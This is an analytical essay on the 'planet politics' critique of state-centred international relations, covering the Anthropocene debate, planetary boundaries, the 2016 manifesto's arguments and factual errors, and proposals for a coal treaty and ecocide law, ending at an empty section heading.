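# Planet politics and the Anthropocene challenge to state-centred international relations

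## International relations, the state and the idea of the Anthropocene

Planet politics is a strand of international relations (IR), the academic discipline that studies relations among states and other actors in world politics. It takes its name from a 2016 manifesto. Its supporters hold that a discipline built around sovereign states cannot understand or prevent planet-wide damage, and that both the discipline and world order need rebuilding around the biosphere. Their argument combines a theory of how states behave with natural science about what people are doing to the Earth.

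### States and anarchy

IR became a university subject after the First World War, and the causes of war have remained close to its centre. In *The Ends of the World*, a critique of IR's neglect of the environment, Harrington (2017) lists the discipline's main concerns as war, security and the effects on states of living in an anarchical international society. Anarchy here means the absence of any authority above states, and it is compatible with a long peace. Its counterpart is sovereignty, a state's recognised claim to final authority over its territory, which rules out any higher authority.

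Three schools of theory draw different conclusions from this. Realists such as Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* appeared in 1979, argue that each state must rely on its own power because it cannot count on others to rescue it. Its neighbours cannot be sure that its weapons are only for defence, so they arm too, and all of them may end up less safe. Cooperation is possible but fragile, because each state must consider whether its partner will gain more than it does. On this view, a government will hesitate to make expensive pollution cuts if a rival could grow stronger by refusing to make them.

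Liberals accept that anarchy exists but think it is less of an obstacle to cooperation. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that states often share interests but fail to act on them because they cannot tell whether other states will keep their word. Treaties, inspections and regular meetings provide this information and give states more to lose by cheating. Much environmental diplomacy follows this logic.

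Constructivists argue that anarchy has no fixed consequences, a point Alexander Wendt made in the title of his 1992 article "Anarchy Is What States Make of It". In his best-known illustration, five North Korean nuclear weapons worry the United States more than five hundred British ones. The difference comes from the governments' history and expectations of each other, not from the weapons themselves. Constructivists also see sovereignty as a shared convention that people can change.

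Although they disagree, all three theories are state-centred in their best-known versions, in that they treat states as the main actors, the main objects of protection and the main source of solutions. Hedley Bull also treated states this way. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), he argued that states without a common ruler can still form a society if they recognise some common interests and regard themselves as bound by common rules. Bull thought five institutions held that society together. An institution in this sense is a settled practice and need not have a headquarters or staff.

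- Diplomacy lets governments communicate, bargain and limit friction.
- International law sets out the rules that states accept as binding, starting with respect for one another's sovereignty.
- The great powers manage crises among themselves and claim special rights in return.
- The balance of power stops any one state from growing strong enough to dictate to the rest.
- War belongs on the list because states have used it to enforce the law and to preserve the balance, as well as to wreck both.

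The first aims of the order that Bull described are the survival of the system of states and the independence of its members. The 2016 manifesto attacks the five institutions by name, in large part because these aims come first.

According to Harrington, IR scholars either ignored the environment or treated it as a stock of resources that helped or hindered a state's strategy. This has only partly changed. Lövbrand, Mobjörk and Söder (2020) analysed 52 journal articles on the Anthropocene and global politics, published between 2010 and 2018, and concluded that the discussion was at the margins of mainstream IR. They found that participants agree the world is fragile and interconnected but disagree over what needs protecting and who should protect it.

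### A proposed epoch and its rejection

The Anthropocene is the proposed name for the period in which human activity has become a main force changing the Earth system. The idea came from Earth system science, which studies the atmosphere, oceans, ice, land and life as one interacting whole. A recollection in Future Earth's *The Evolution of Earth System Science* describes a workshop at the end of the 1990s where researchers compared new records of past climate and of the carbon cycle. The two had changed closely together for at least 420,000 years, which the participants took as strong evidence that the Earth operates as a single system.

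The following year the same research programme met in Cuernavaca, Mexico. Colleagues kept referring to the Holocene, the epoch that began about 11,700 years ago at the end of the last glaciation, and the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen said the present should be called the Anthropocene instead. The biologist Eugene Stoermer had been using the word since the 1980s. That May, Crutzen and Stoermer (2000) made the formal case in a two-page newsletter article, *The Anthropocene*, by comparing human and natural processes. Factories fixed more nitrogen for fertiliser than all land ecosystems fixed naturally. Burning coal and oil released at least twice as much sulphur dioxide as all natural sources together. People had transformed 30 to 50 per cent of the land surface and were using more than half of the accessible fresh water. Crutzen and Stoermer suggested that the epoch began in the late eighteenth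 century, because ice cores show carbon dioxide and methane beginning to rise then, and they noted that James Watt's steam engine dates from the same years. They admitted the choice was somewhat arbitrary.

Harrington recounts a proposal by the climate scientists Simon Lewis and Mark Maslin to date the Anthropocene from 1610, when atmospheric carbon dioxide reached a low point. It had fallen after violence and disease following the European conquest killed tens of millions of people in the Americas and farming there collapsed. Who is blamed for the Anthropocene depends on whether the account begins with colonisation, begins with the steam engine, or treats "humanity" as a whole as responsible. The same dispute has produced rival names, including the Capitalocene.

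Geologists considered the narrower question of whether to add the Anthropocene to the official geological time scale as an epoch. A working group spent more than a decade on it and proposed a start in 1952. *The Anthropocene is not an epoch*, published in The Conversation, explains that the marker was radioactive fallout from hydrogen bomb tests and the reference site was a bed of mud in Crawford Lake, Canada. The proposal went first to the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, the panel responsible for the most recent part of geological time, which voted between 1 February and 4 March 2024. Twelve members opposed the proposal, four supported it and three abstained, according to the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS). The Institut Botànic de Barcelona (2024) gives two abstentions and a total of 18 members. The discrepancy does not affect the outcome, since approval needed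 60 per cent and about a fifth of the panel supported the proposal.

The objections mostly concerned scale. Meghie Rodrigues reported several of them in Eos in April 2024. Epochs normally last a very long time, and the palaeontologist Fernanda Quaglio called eighty years "a drop in the ocean" by comparison. The sedimentary geologist Renato de Almeida pointed out that the animals and plants of the Holocene are still here, and that geologists cannot define an epoch by changes that have yet to happen. Philip Gibbard, a member of the panel, preferred to call the Anthropocene an "event", a looser category with no fixed boundary in the rocks. Martin Head, the panel's second vice-chair, who was on the losing side, alleged breaches of the panel's statutes and said that the working group had no chance to revise its proposal in light of new results.

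On 20 March IUGS (2024) let the vote stand. In the same statement, it predicted that scientists, politicians and the public would keep using "Anthropocene", and called the term an "invaluable descriptor of human impact on the Earth system". Such unofficial use has a precedent in "Quaternary", which geologists used in its present sense for decades before its official approval in 2009, as Almeida told Eos.

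The loss to planet politics is fairly small because its argument depends on the descriptive claim that human activity now alters how the Earth works, and the geologists' dispute was over classification. Almeida opposed the epoch but accepted everything that scientists have reported about human impact. Writers on the Anthropocene can no longer present it as a new epoch with the official backing of geology, and some of the earlier literature now seems premature in describing the Holocene as already over.

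### How scientists set a planetary boundary

In 2009, Johan Rockström and colleagues tried to define how much human impact is too much. They proposed planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits for nine Earth system processes. Crossing a limit raises the risk of large, harmful change. The researchers track each process with one or two measurable indicators, called control variables, and take the Holocene as the baseline because farming, cities and writing all arose in its unusually steady conditions. They then draw two lines, the boundary at the end of the safe range and another at the start of high risk.

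Measurements support a range for the carbon dioxide boundary, and the decision to set it at the cautious end is a judgement about how much risk to run. Before industrialisation the air held about 280 parts per million (ppm). Rockström's group drew partly on evidence from the distant past, and noted that the planet was largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell below roughly 450 ppm, give or take 100. They set the boundary at 350 ppm, the lower end of that range. An older table of the boundaries, which the news service idw carried when the level was 396.5 ppm, labels the span from 350 to 450 ppm a "zone of uncertainty".

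Atmospheric carbon dioxide passed the 350 ppm boundary in 1987, according to Thompson's *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* (2026). It averaged 426.8 ppm in 2025, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Greenhouse gas levels once again reach record high* (2026). The *Global Carbon Budget 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 average at 425.6 ppm and projects 427.7 ppm for 2026. Both 2025 figures are about three-quarters of the way from the boundary to the high-risk line of 450 ppm. At the projected growth of 2.2 ppm a year, the concentration would reach that line in roughly a decade.

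Climate change has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which measures the extra heat that human activity causes the Earth to retain. The safe limit is 1 watt per square metre, and high risk begins at 1.5. The current value is 3.1, according to Globaia's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), which accompanies the latest official assessment. The assessment therefore places climate change in the high-risk zone, even though carbon dioxide alone has not reached it.

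The assessment itself is PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. It counts seven of the nine boundaries as crossed. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, gives the breakdown:

| Zone | Processes |
|---|---|
| High risk | Climate change; biosphere integrity (the condition of living nature); biogeochemical flows (nitrogen and phosphorus); novel entities (synthetic chemicals, plastics and the like) |
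| Increasing risk | Land-system change; freshwater change; ocean acidification |
| Safe | Stratospheric ozone depletion; atmospheric aerosols, although some regions such as South Asia are over the limit |

Crossing a planetary boundary raises the risk of disaster without making it certain, which the Earth system scientist Katherine Richardson, quoted by Thompson, compares to the way high blood pressure raises the risk of a heart attack. Some of the nine boundaries are measured better than others. Researchers judge that the limit for novel entities has been breached, although they have no single number for it. Globaia's *Planetary Boundaries* (2026) adds that each edition of the assessment applies its own definitions to the readings, so a reading can worsen because the science changed. In November 2026 Su, Rockström and colleagues proposed limits for the world's ice, snow and frozen ground,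 which could become a tenth boundary.

### The global and the planetary

The historian Dipesh Chakrabarty argues that the Anthropocene should not be treated as one more of the "global" problems that IR scholars have long written about. Chakrabarty uses "globe" to mean the world that people have joined together through trade, empire, migration and finance. The "planet" is the Earth system, which existed long before those connections. *Author's Response*, Chakrabarty's reply to critics of a book on the subject, stresses that people know the planet in this sense only through a particular science, which has roots in superpower competition in space and was formalised by NASA in the 1980s. The planet is a condition of human existence, but nobody can negotiate with it, and there is no "communicative relationship" between it and us.

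Chakrabarty holds that the rapid growth of the world economy since the 1950s made people notice the planet by disturbing it. The history of capitalism and empire is therefore necessary for understanding the present crisis, but it is not sufficient, because it is a history of relations among people, and the carbon cycle operates on other scales.

When a power station in Poland burns coal, the carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere and mixes with emissions from everywhere else. The *Global Carbon Budget 2026* estimates that humans emitted 11.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2025. Of this, 4.4 billion stayed in the atmosphere, the ocean absorbed 3.2 billion, and plants and soils absorbed 3.6 billion, with a small remainder that the estimates do not explain. The carbon dioxide that the ocean absorbs makes seawater more acidic. Harrington cites a 26 per cent rise in acidity since pre-industrial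 times, and expects it to stunt marine organisms, especially at lower latitudes, and to change where fish are plentiful.

A tropical fishing community may then lose part of its catch, and nobody can trace the loss to the Polish chimney or to any other. When a factory poisons a river upstream of a border, by contrast, the government downstream can identify the source, complain to the other government and perhaps win compensation. It is clear which states should negotiate. Carbon dioxide has no such crossing point, and much of the process takes place in air and open ocean that belong to no state. Emissions can even threaten the territory on which sovereignty depends, without any invasion. Tuvalu and Kiribati, two of the atoll states that Lövbrand and colleagues mention, could lose habitable land to the sea.

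The mismatch between the state and the Earth system has limits. The Polish government can order a power station on its territory to close, which no planetary body can do. Chakrabarty does not claim to settle what follows from this, and describes awareness of the planet as "pre-political", meaning that it informs politics without dictating the form it should take. Judging the state therefore requires further argument beyond a description of the Earth system.

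## The manifesto's case against a discipline built on states

*Planet Politics* (Burke, Fishel and colleagues, 2016) declared that the discipline of IR and the institutions it studies are both failing the planet. The journal *Millennium* published it, with the subtitle "A Manifesto from the End of IR", directly after Harrington's article on IR's neglect of the environment. Of its five authors, Anthony Burke worked in Australia, Stefanie Fishel and Daniel Levine in the United States, and Audra Mitchell and Simon Dalby in Canada. Dalby, a geographer, had published a book on security and environmental change in 2009. Levine had argued in *Recovering International Relations* (2012) that the discipline had a vocation to build up the knowledge needed to look after a heavily armed and divided world. The five asked why IR scholars had not taken on a similar task now that the main danger was ecological.

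They wrote before and after the Paris climate conference of December 2015. Part of the text still places the end of 2020 "just five years away", while the notes cite websites visited as late as February 2016. Paris gave them some hope, and they compared the agreement to a window that had appeared high on the wall of a locked prison cell. In his introduction to *Can world politics save planet Earth?* (2017), an online forum on the manifesto, Burke explained that they had written out of alarm at the ecological crisis and because political leaders had failed to see it and act. He compared the crisis to disasters that governments had brought on by ignoring warnings, from the harsh peace of 1919 to the invasion of Iraq.

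Burke and colleagues wrote a manifesto instead of an ordinary article because they thought the world had enough reports and policy debates and lacked new practices, ideas and stories. They also wanted to shock other IR scholars into rethinking the field, and to reject the model of the lone scholar by writing collectively. The last line, "Animals of the world, unite!", adapts the *Communist Manifesto* of 1848, and a note extends "animals" to plants and bacteria. In the abstract, which is calmer, they hope to begin a dialogue about the limits of IR and about legal and institutional reform.

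The manifesto admits in another note that its declarative style prevented a patient account of the discipline's weaknesses, and that this was left to later work. Readers therefore have to piece the argument together from ten short sections.

### The argument step by step

1. Human society and nature now form one system, which Burke and colleagues call "social nature".
2. The main theories of IR, and the institutions through which states deal with one another, treat society and nature as separate.
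3. Those institutions work by bargaining over the interests of states, and physical limits do not move to suit a bargain.
4. IR therefore fails as knowledge, because scholars cannot see the main danger clearly, and as practice, because governments cannot prevent it.

"Planet Politics" argues most fully for treating human society and nature as a single system. Deforestation and farming have changed the mix of species on most fertile land. People have diverted rivers, altered the nitrogen and phosphorus cycles, and left enough plastic on some beaches to form a new kind of sediment. Human decisions also affect how other species cope with warming, since a city or a wheat field may block a plant or animal that needs to move to cooler ground. Older writing on geopolitics took the physical setting for granted. A naval planner in 1900 could treat the Arctic ice as a permanent barrier and think only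 about the fleets on either side of it. Burke and colleagues argue that states and companies are now changing this setting, so explanations of international politics should include it.

The manifesto then goes further and calls human activity and nature "existentially indistinguishable", which the evidence does not establish. Two things can affect each other strongly and remain different. Climate scientists have to separate human from natural influences to estimate how much of the warming people have caused. Burke's own introduction to the 2017 forum describes ecological change as partly independent of human will. The argument does not need this stronger claim, because scholars would have to study society and nature together even if the two only interacted.

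The manifesto offers much less support for the charge that IR treats humans and nature as separate. Burke and colleagues attribute to the discipline a "silent Cartesian assumption", after René Descartes, who divided mind from matter. They group realism, liberalism and constructivism together as centred on states and committed to Hedley Bull's five institutions, but they do not show where Waltz, Keohane or Wendt makes this assumption in a specific work. They count feminism as a fourth major approach, crediting it for questioning the state and mildly criticising it for remaining focused on humans. The charge fits Waltz well enough, since he explains world politics by how power is distributed among states and leaves out the physical world. It is harder to know what would count against the charge, because even a scholar who spent a career on climate treaties could be accused of treating the climate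 as an outside problem that states negotiate about.

Burke and colleagues are right about the physics of climate bargaining but treat its politics too hastily. They cited India's environment minister, who said after the 2014 Lima climate talks that developing countries needed "equitable carbon space". They objected that nobody can divide the atmosphere along the lines of state sovereignty, and that there was no space left to divide. They similarly rejected emissions trading because carbon dioxide had already passed the safe level of 350 ppm.

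A physical limit may narrow the options open to governments, but it still leaves them with hard choices about shares and risks. Villagers who share a single well cannot negotiate a higher yield, but because the yield is fixed, they have to negotiate with each other about who draws how much. Similarly, even a world that has agreed to stop emitting carbon will go on emitting it for years while it replaces its power stations and vehicles, and somebody has to decide whose emissions fall first. The 350 ppm limit is itself partly a judgement about risk.

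The manifesto has better evidence about how the bargaining works in practice. Climate negotiations proceed by consensus, so a few reluctant governments can delay or weaken a deal. The decision that adopted the Paris Agreement acknowledged that the cuts states had volunteered would not keep warming below 2°C. According to the manifesto, the countries bound by the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 cut emissions to 29 per cent below what they would otherwise have been, while global emissions rose by 40 per cent up to 2009.

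Those numbers show that governments had done too little by 2016, but not why. Elsewhere in the manifesto, Burke and colleagues blame corporate lobbying and write that "we do not have a coal problem, we have a capitalism problem". If capitalism is the deeper cause, a world order with less state bargaining could go on burning coal. But if the deeper cause is state bargaining, rival governments would still be tempted to let others make the cuts even after capitalism was abolished. Burke and colleagues condemn both without weighing one against the other.

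### A discipline and a world order under one name

Burke and colleagues use "International Relations" for both a field of study and the states, treaties and organisations it studies. This lets them treat the failure of one as the failure of the other without arguing for the link. But scholars can describe a system accurately even when it works badly.

A good part of the manifesto's case against states comes from state-centred theory. Realists can already explain from anarchy and rivalry why climate talks disappoint, and the manifesto uses the same ideas. It criticises "spoilers" who exploit the consensus rule, and it recommends a treaty against coal partly because such a treaty would let states act "without fear of free riders", meaning states that benefit from others' cuts and make none themselves. In *Can world politics save planet Earth?*, Fishel restated the problem in Waltz's vocabulary,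 as an "anarchical, self-help system" with nobody to enforce the rules.

"Planet Politics" suggests a link between the two failures. In its account, scholars after 1945 prized technical, value-free knowledge because open-ended political argument seemed too dangerous in a nuclear age, and the public accepted this narrowing of politics partly in return for rising consumption, which deepened the ecological crisis. It cites the social theorists Herbert Marcuse and Jürgen Habermas for the general idea of such a trade. It gives no evidence that university IR departments did much to bring the trade about, and governments and companies would probably have pursued economic growth whatever IR professors had taught.

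The manifesto concedes late in the text that "IR can still explain the world of states and power politics", but only by pushing ecological upheaval to the margins. Earlier it denies that this is "a world of power politics" at all. The two statements are compatible only if the complaint is that IR leaves something out, which is easier to defend than the complaint that IR is simply wrong. A theory might correctly predict which of two navies will win control of a fishing ground but not whether any fish will be left there, which is a serious gap for the people who live by fishing.

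Scholars can fill a gap in a theory without discarding it, however, and on this point the manifesto is more moderate than its title. Burke and colleagues do not want Earth system science to replace IR, because that science cannot explain how to bring about social change. They expect realists, liberals, constructivists and feminists to go on arguing with ecological thinkers. They leave open whether planet politics should be a new field alongside IR or a return to an older, broader IR that borrowed freely from other disciplines. Their firmest demand is that the ecological crisis move from the margins of IR to its centre.

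The claim about world order is bolder, and the concession does not weaken it. If power politics keeps emissions high, then a discipline that explains power politics explains something essential about the crisis, and the fault lies with the practice of power politics. Burke and colleagues accept that people will have to work with "flawed institutions" in the near term, and they credit France, the United States and China with saving the Paris conference from complete failure. Their proposals for a coal treaty, new crimes and seats for ecosystems depend on the claim about world order, because showing that IR journals have been narrow would not be enough to justify them.

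### Extinction as a gap in IR

Survival is one of IR's central concerns, so the authors find it strange that its scholars say almost nothing about the possible loss of most species. Mitchell develops the point in *Is IR going extinct?* (2017). Writers on nuclear war and other catastrophes have treated extinction as death on the largest scale. Mitchell calls this a category mistake, because death happens to living beings, while extinction ends a form of life and everything it might have become.

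Suppose one disease kills ten thousand seabirds from a species of ten million, and another kills the last ten thousand of a different species. The first species can recover within a few years, but the second is extinct, and whatever lived on or alongside it has lost it for good. A security policy that measured harm by casualties would treat the two events as equal. Mitchell responds by proposing a "cosmopolitics", a politics that makes room for nonhuman beings and forces. It would rest on gratitude for existence and on openness to new worlds, even if humanity comes to an end.

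The distinction is sound, but governments were already using a version of it. Since the 1970s, a treaty known as CITES has restricted trade in endangered species according to their risk of extinction, so officials can treat a rare parrot differently from a common one without a new theory of being. Mitchell's argument is stronger against security theorists, whose standard terms for threats to states and populations don't obviously cover the loss of a kind of life. It gives little help to a government choosing which species to save first.

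In the manifesto, Burke and colleagues overstate the threat of mass extinction. They define it as the loss of more than three quarters of existing life forms, then call it a "comprehensive negation" that threatens the survival of earthly life. Up to a quarter of life forms would remain under their definition. Life has recovered from five earlier mass extinctions, although each recovery took millions of years, far too long to help the people living through a sixth.

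### Errors in the science

Burke and colleagues ask IR scholars to learn from natural scientists, but they misreport those scientists' work in several places.

The manifesto misreports a figure from the 2014 *Living Planet Report* by the conservation organisation WWF when it says that 52 per cent of species went extinct between 1970 and 2010. The report followed thousands of populations of mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish, and found that their size had fallen by an average of 52 per cent. A species can lose half its members and still be far from extinct. The manifesto's introduction also contradicts the claim, since it puts the number of vertebrate species lost since 1500 at 617, or about 1 per cent of those known.

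The same introduction states that half of all wild animals have disappeared, which is closer to WWF's finding but still wrong. If one population falls from 100 animals to 10 and another stays at 10,000, the simple average decline is 45 per cent, although fewer than one animal in a hundred has disappeared. WWF uses a more complex average, but small populations can distort it in the same way.

The manifesto also errs in citing a 2006 study in *Science* by the marine ecologist Boris Worm and colleagues for the prediction that all marine fish species could be extinct by 2048. Worm's group looked only at species that people catch. They counted a species as collapsed once the annual catch fell below 10 per cent of its recorded maximum, and calculated that every fished species would reach that point by 2048 if the trend continued. A collapsed species can survive, as cod have off Newfoundland, where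 the fishery collapsed in the early 1990s. The manifesto's introduction again puts it better, referring to the collapse of major fisheries by mid-century. By 2009 Worm had joined critics of the projection in a new study, which found that fishing pressure had recently fallen in five of ten well-studied ecosystems, though 63 per cent of the assessed stocks still needed rebuilding.

"Planet Politics" also misreports the planetary boundaries. It says the 2009 study found that three had been crossed: climate change, ocean acidification and ozone. Rockström's group did find three, but they were climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. The group placed ozone and, at that time, ocean acidification within their limits. The manifesto also says there are nine processes but lists eight, leaving out synthetic chemicals and other novel entities.

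The manifesto makes two further mistakes, about sea level and the Paris Agreement. It mentions worst-case scenarios in which the sea rises by 2 to 2.5 metres by 2040, whereas the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected in 2021 a likely rise of roughly 15 to 30 centimetres by 2050. It also describes the 1.5°C target as part of the agreement's preamble and not a formal goal. The target is in the operative text, in Article 2, which sets out the agreement's aims, although it commits the parties only to "pursuing efforts" to stay within 1.5°C.

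Correcting these figures would not undermine the premise that human activity is changing the Earth system in dangerous ways. An average fall of 52 per cent in the monitored populations is alarming even without exaggeration, and the latest assessment found that seven boundaries had been crossed, compared with three in the 2009 study.

The errors do more damage to the political conclusions. Burke and colleagues demand rapid and fundamental change partly because they think disaster is very near. If the oceans lost all their fish within three decades, there would be little time to improve existing treaties. A slower decline, with some fisheries recovering under national management, leaves more room for reform. The ozone error is especially awkward because states dealt with ozone depletion by treaty. Burke and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that standard international regimes can manage it,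 which is hard to reconcile with listing it among the boundaries already crossed. By misplacing the 1.5°C goal in the preamble, they also make diplomacy look weaker than it was.

Another objection applies even if all the manifesto's figures are correct. A contributor to *Can world politics save planet Earth?* argued that Burke and colleagues cannot use science to make their politics urgent and also keep it from overruling other points of view. Once scientists take a political position, opponents can treat their findings as something to bargain over or reject. The contributor added that scientists can estimate what will happen if emissions continue, but their findings cannot establish which outcome is preferable. Burke and colleagues partly anticipated this objection by denying that scientific findings are beyond dispute or have only one political meaning. That answer is reasonable, but it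 fits poorly with their claim that "the planet is telling us" which freedoms we can no longer have. Someone has to decide which freedoms to give up, and measuring carbon dioxide does not determine who should make that decision.

### How much IR scholars write about the planet

The manifesto asks why IR scholars "have not engaged with the planetary real". This is too strong as a claim about the whole discipline. Falkner (2026), in *Historicizing Global Environmental Politics*, describes a mature field of research that dates from the 1970s, has its own textbooks and journals, and is arguably a branch of IR. The manifesto cites some of this work, and its better claim is that the work has stayed at the edges of IR. Several scholars have tested that claim by counting articles.

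Jessica Green and Thomas Hale, who summarised their findings on the political science blog Duck of Minerva in 2017, used a database of 5,306 articles from 12 leading IR journals. Coders had recorded the subject of each article, and 124 articles had a substantive focus on the environment. Only two dealt with fisheries. Sending, Øverland and Hornburg (2020) looked for articles on climate change and related topics in five major journals. George Moody published a larger count on the website E-IR in February 2024. He searched the 25 IR journals with the highest citation scores for "Anthropocene", "climate change", "global warming" and "climate crisis", and checked the title and abstract of every result. He also read all the abstracts in four of the journals and found nothing that the search had missed.

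| Count | Journals and years | Topic | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Hale | 12 journals, 1980–2012 | Environment | 2.34% |
| Sending and colleagues | 5 journals, 2015–2019 | Climate change and related topics | 0.76% |
| Moody | 25 journals, 2017–2021 | Climate change or the Anthropocene | 6% |

The figures do not form a trend, because each study used different journals and a different definition of the topic. Moody's 6 per cent probably overstates the discipline's attention to climate change. His 25 journals include *Global Environmental Politics*, where 43.4 per cent of articles concerned climate change, and *Marine Policy*, where 12 per cent did. Many IR scholars would not regard *Marine Policy* as an IR journal. Three of the 25 journals, including the prestigious *World Politics*, published nothing on climate change in the five years. Moody adds that climate change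 often appears only as a case study to test a theory about something else.

A small share does not by itself prove neglect, since a discipline has many subjects to cover and articles on human rights were about as rare in Green and Hale's database. The environment differs in how important IR scholars say it is. In a 2016 poll that Green and Hale used, 51 per cent of US-based scholars placed climate change among the three most important policy issues facing the country, but in a 2014 survey about 7 per cent named the environment as a primary or secondary research interest.

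Attention to the Anthropocene has grown since the manifesto appeared. In *Where is the Anthropocene?* (2020), Simangan reviewed what IR scholars had published on the idea and found that it had opened new areas for theory. But she criticised much of this work for treating human experience as the same everywhere and relying on Western ways of thinking. In *How should IR deal with the “end of the world”?* (2023), she called the Anthropocene "no longer a newcomer" to the field.

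The counts support the complaint that environmental research has been marginal, but they cannot show that state-centred theory is to blame. Scholars who accept the numbers disagree about the cause. Green and Hale point to teaching and gender. Of 3,343 articles that a colleague found on graduate reading lists at 42 leading universities, 13 were about the environment, so few students encounter the subject. Women make up 34 per cent of environmental specialists, compared with 26 per cent of other IR scholars, and they publish less in the top journals. Green and Hale think that political scientists already have effective concepts for these problems and should apply them more often. On this view, a department could do much to address the neglect by changing its reading list.

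Moody doubts that such repairs will be enough, since the numbers hardly improved after Green and Hale wrote. He borrows from the novelist Amitav Ghosh, who argued that serious fiction neglects climate change because the realist novel, with its focus on individual lives and probable events, makes catastrophe seem out of place. Moody thinks academic disciplines have similar built-in blind spots because they reflect the societies that created them. In the Soviet Union, IR was not a separate discipline, and scholars worked on its questions under headings such as history, law and "scientific communism". Russian universities set up IR departments only after the Soviet state collapsed. Moody expects a society able to deal with climate change would reorganise its social sciences just as deeply.

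This is the best available support for the manifesto's view that the trouble lies in how IR scholars think as well as in what they study. But it is only an analogy, and the Soviet example shows a discipline changing after a political order had fallen, whereas Burke and colleagues hope that a changed discipline will help bring about a new order. More articles on climate would not settle the matter either, because a journal could fill every issue with studies of climate negotiations that treat the climate as one more thing for states to bargain over. A better test would be whether scholars who start from the biosphere can explain or predict something about world politics that scholars using Green and Hale's familiar concepts miss.

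## Proposed laws and institutions for the planet

"Planet Politics: A Manifesto from the End of IR" proposed a treaty against coal, a new international crime and a council with seats for ecosystems. Burke and Fishel have kept revising these plans since 2016, gradually shifting votes from governments to representatives of nature. In *Children of a Modest Star* (2024), the political scientist Jonathan Blake and the historian Nils Gilman also blame national sovereignty for the poor handling of climate change and pandemics, but they would put scientific experts at the top. Neither pair would abolish the state, so both have to explain why governments would obey another authority.

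### A treaty to end coal

The Coal Convention would ban the mining and burning of coal. Burke and colleagues model it on the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions and justify it on health as well as climate grounds. They cite estimates that coal pollution kills 22,300 people a year in Europe, 13,000 in the United States and between 80,000 and 115,000 in India.

Burke and Fishel restated the case in *Politics for the planet*, a June 2016 article in The Conversation that attributes 80 per cent of the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide since 1870 to coal. This figure is far too high because it compares all of coal's emissions with only the part of total emissions that stayed in the air. Coal's share of total emissions over the period is about a third, still more than any other fuel's.

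A coal ban would be easier to police than a ban on nerve gas, since satellites can show whether a power station is running. But states would find it much harder to accept, because coal still generates about a third of the world's electricity, while most armies could manage without chemical weapons by the time states agreed to ban them in 1993.

The treaty would remove the fear of free riders only once the main coal users had joined. Until then, a member that closes its coal power stations may lose factories to a country that keeps them open. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with non-members partly by restricting trade with them in certain chemicals, but the manifesto has no equivalent.

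*A coal elimination treaty 2030*, published by Burke and Fishel in 2020, made the plan more detailed by proposing to phase out coal by the end of the decade. They call this a "supply-side" measure because it limits the coal that companies mine as well as the emissions that governments count. In *Coal Elimination Treaty needed urgently* (2020), a statement from his university, UNSW, Burke called the Paris Agreement a great success but said it was not cutting emissions fast enough.

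Burke and Fishel suggest three ways to negotiate the coal treaty. One, according to the Australian energy news site RenewEconomy, is to work within the existing UN climate convention, although the manifesto had blamed the convention's consensus rule for years of delay. Another is to copy the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. States without such weapons wrote that treaty without the nuclear powers, hoping a legal ban would first stigmatize the weapons and eventually help eliminate them. Island states could write a coal treaty the same way without waiting for China or India, though it would not bind those two countries.

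The 2030 deadline is the weakest part of the proposed treaty to end coal use. In the UK Energy Research Centre's *For developing world to quit coal*, researchers examined pathways that climate modellers had drawn up for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. To follow them, India, China and South Africa would have to give up coal power more than twice as fast as any electricity system of similar size has ever switched fuels. A treaty that ended all coal use by 2030 would require a change at least as fast. The researchers prefer the timetable of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, a group of countries founded in 2017, under which rich countries stop by 2030 and the rest by 2050. *Coal Elimination Treaty*, a campaign page from the Planet Politics Institute, which Fishel co-leads, gives the end date as the early 2030s and promises support for mining communities. States have not adopted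 any such treaty.

### Crimes against biodiversity

In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig caused an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico that lasted for months, and dolphins were still dying in unusual numbers years later. Burke and colleagues use the case to argue that the law should recognise "crimes against biodiversity". They suggest the law could treat a community of dolphins much as it treats a nation or an ethnic group, so that prosecutors would not have to argue over whether each animal is a person.

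In The Conversation, Burke and Fishel list three kinds of crime:

- acts that help to drive an endangered species to extinction, such as poaching or the destruction of its habitat;
- unnecessary killing of animals on a large scale;
- the destruction of ecosystems, for example by dumping mining waste in a river.

Farming and fishing would remain legal unless they involved mistreatment or destroyed other wildlife. To justify placing the crime of wiping out species beside genocide, Burke and Fishel draw on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought crimes against humanity were distinctively evil because they attack human diversity. They argue that extinction caused in this way likewise attacks the diversity of life on which everyone depends.

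To convict someone of genocide, a prosecutor must prove that the accused meant to destroy a group. Burke and Fishel would drop the intent requirement for environmental damage, because oil companies, for example, rarely intend to kill dolphins. They would require only a strong link between the activity and the damage. They cite "depraved heart murder" in American law, which covers someone who fires a gun into a crowd without meaning to kill any particular person. But that doctrine still requires proof that the shooter ignored an obvious danger. If a causal link were enough, a court could convict a ship's captain who unknowingly carried an invasive species in the ballast tanks.

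Burke and Fishel's later work is more careful on this point. *Institutionalising Multispecies Justice* (2024), which they wrote with Celermajer and four others, backs the campaign to make "ecocide" a crime before the International Criminal Court. The definition that a panel of lawyers drafted in 2021 covers "unlawful or wanton" acts by people who know that they are likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-lasting damage to the environment. Celermajer and colleagues would keep the requirement of knowledge but delete "unlawful or wanton", because national law permits a great deal of destruction and the panel's definition of "wanton" excuses damage if the social and economic benefits are large enough.

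A government should not be able to excuse an international crime by licensing it, but the proposal to delete "wanton" from the definition of ecocide is harder to defend. An engineer who builds a dam knows that it will flood a valley. Without "wanton", judges could not consider whether the dam supplied a million people with clean power, and would have to rely on "severe" to separate crimes from ordinary construction. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so neither the company nor the government behind the dam could be a defendant. The court's member states have not yet added ecocide to its statute.

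### Seats for ecosystems

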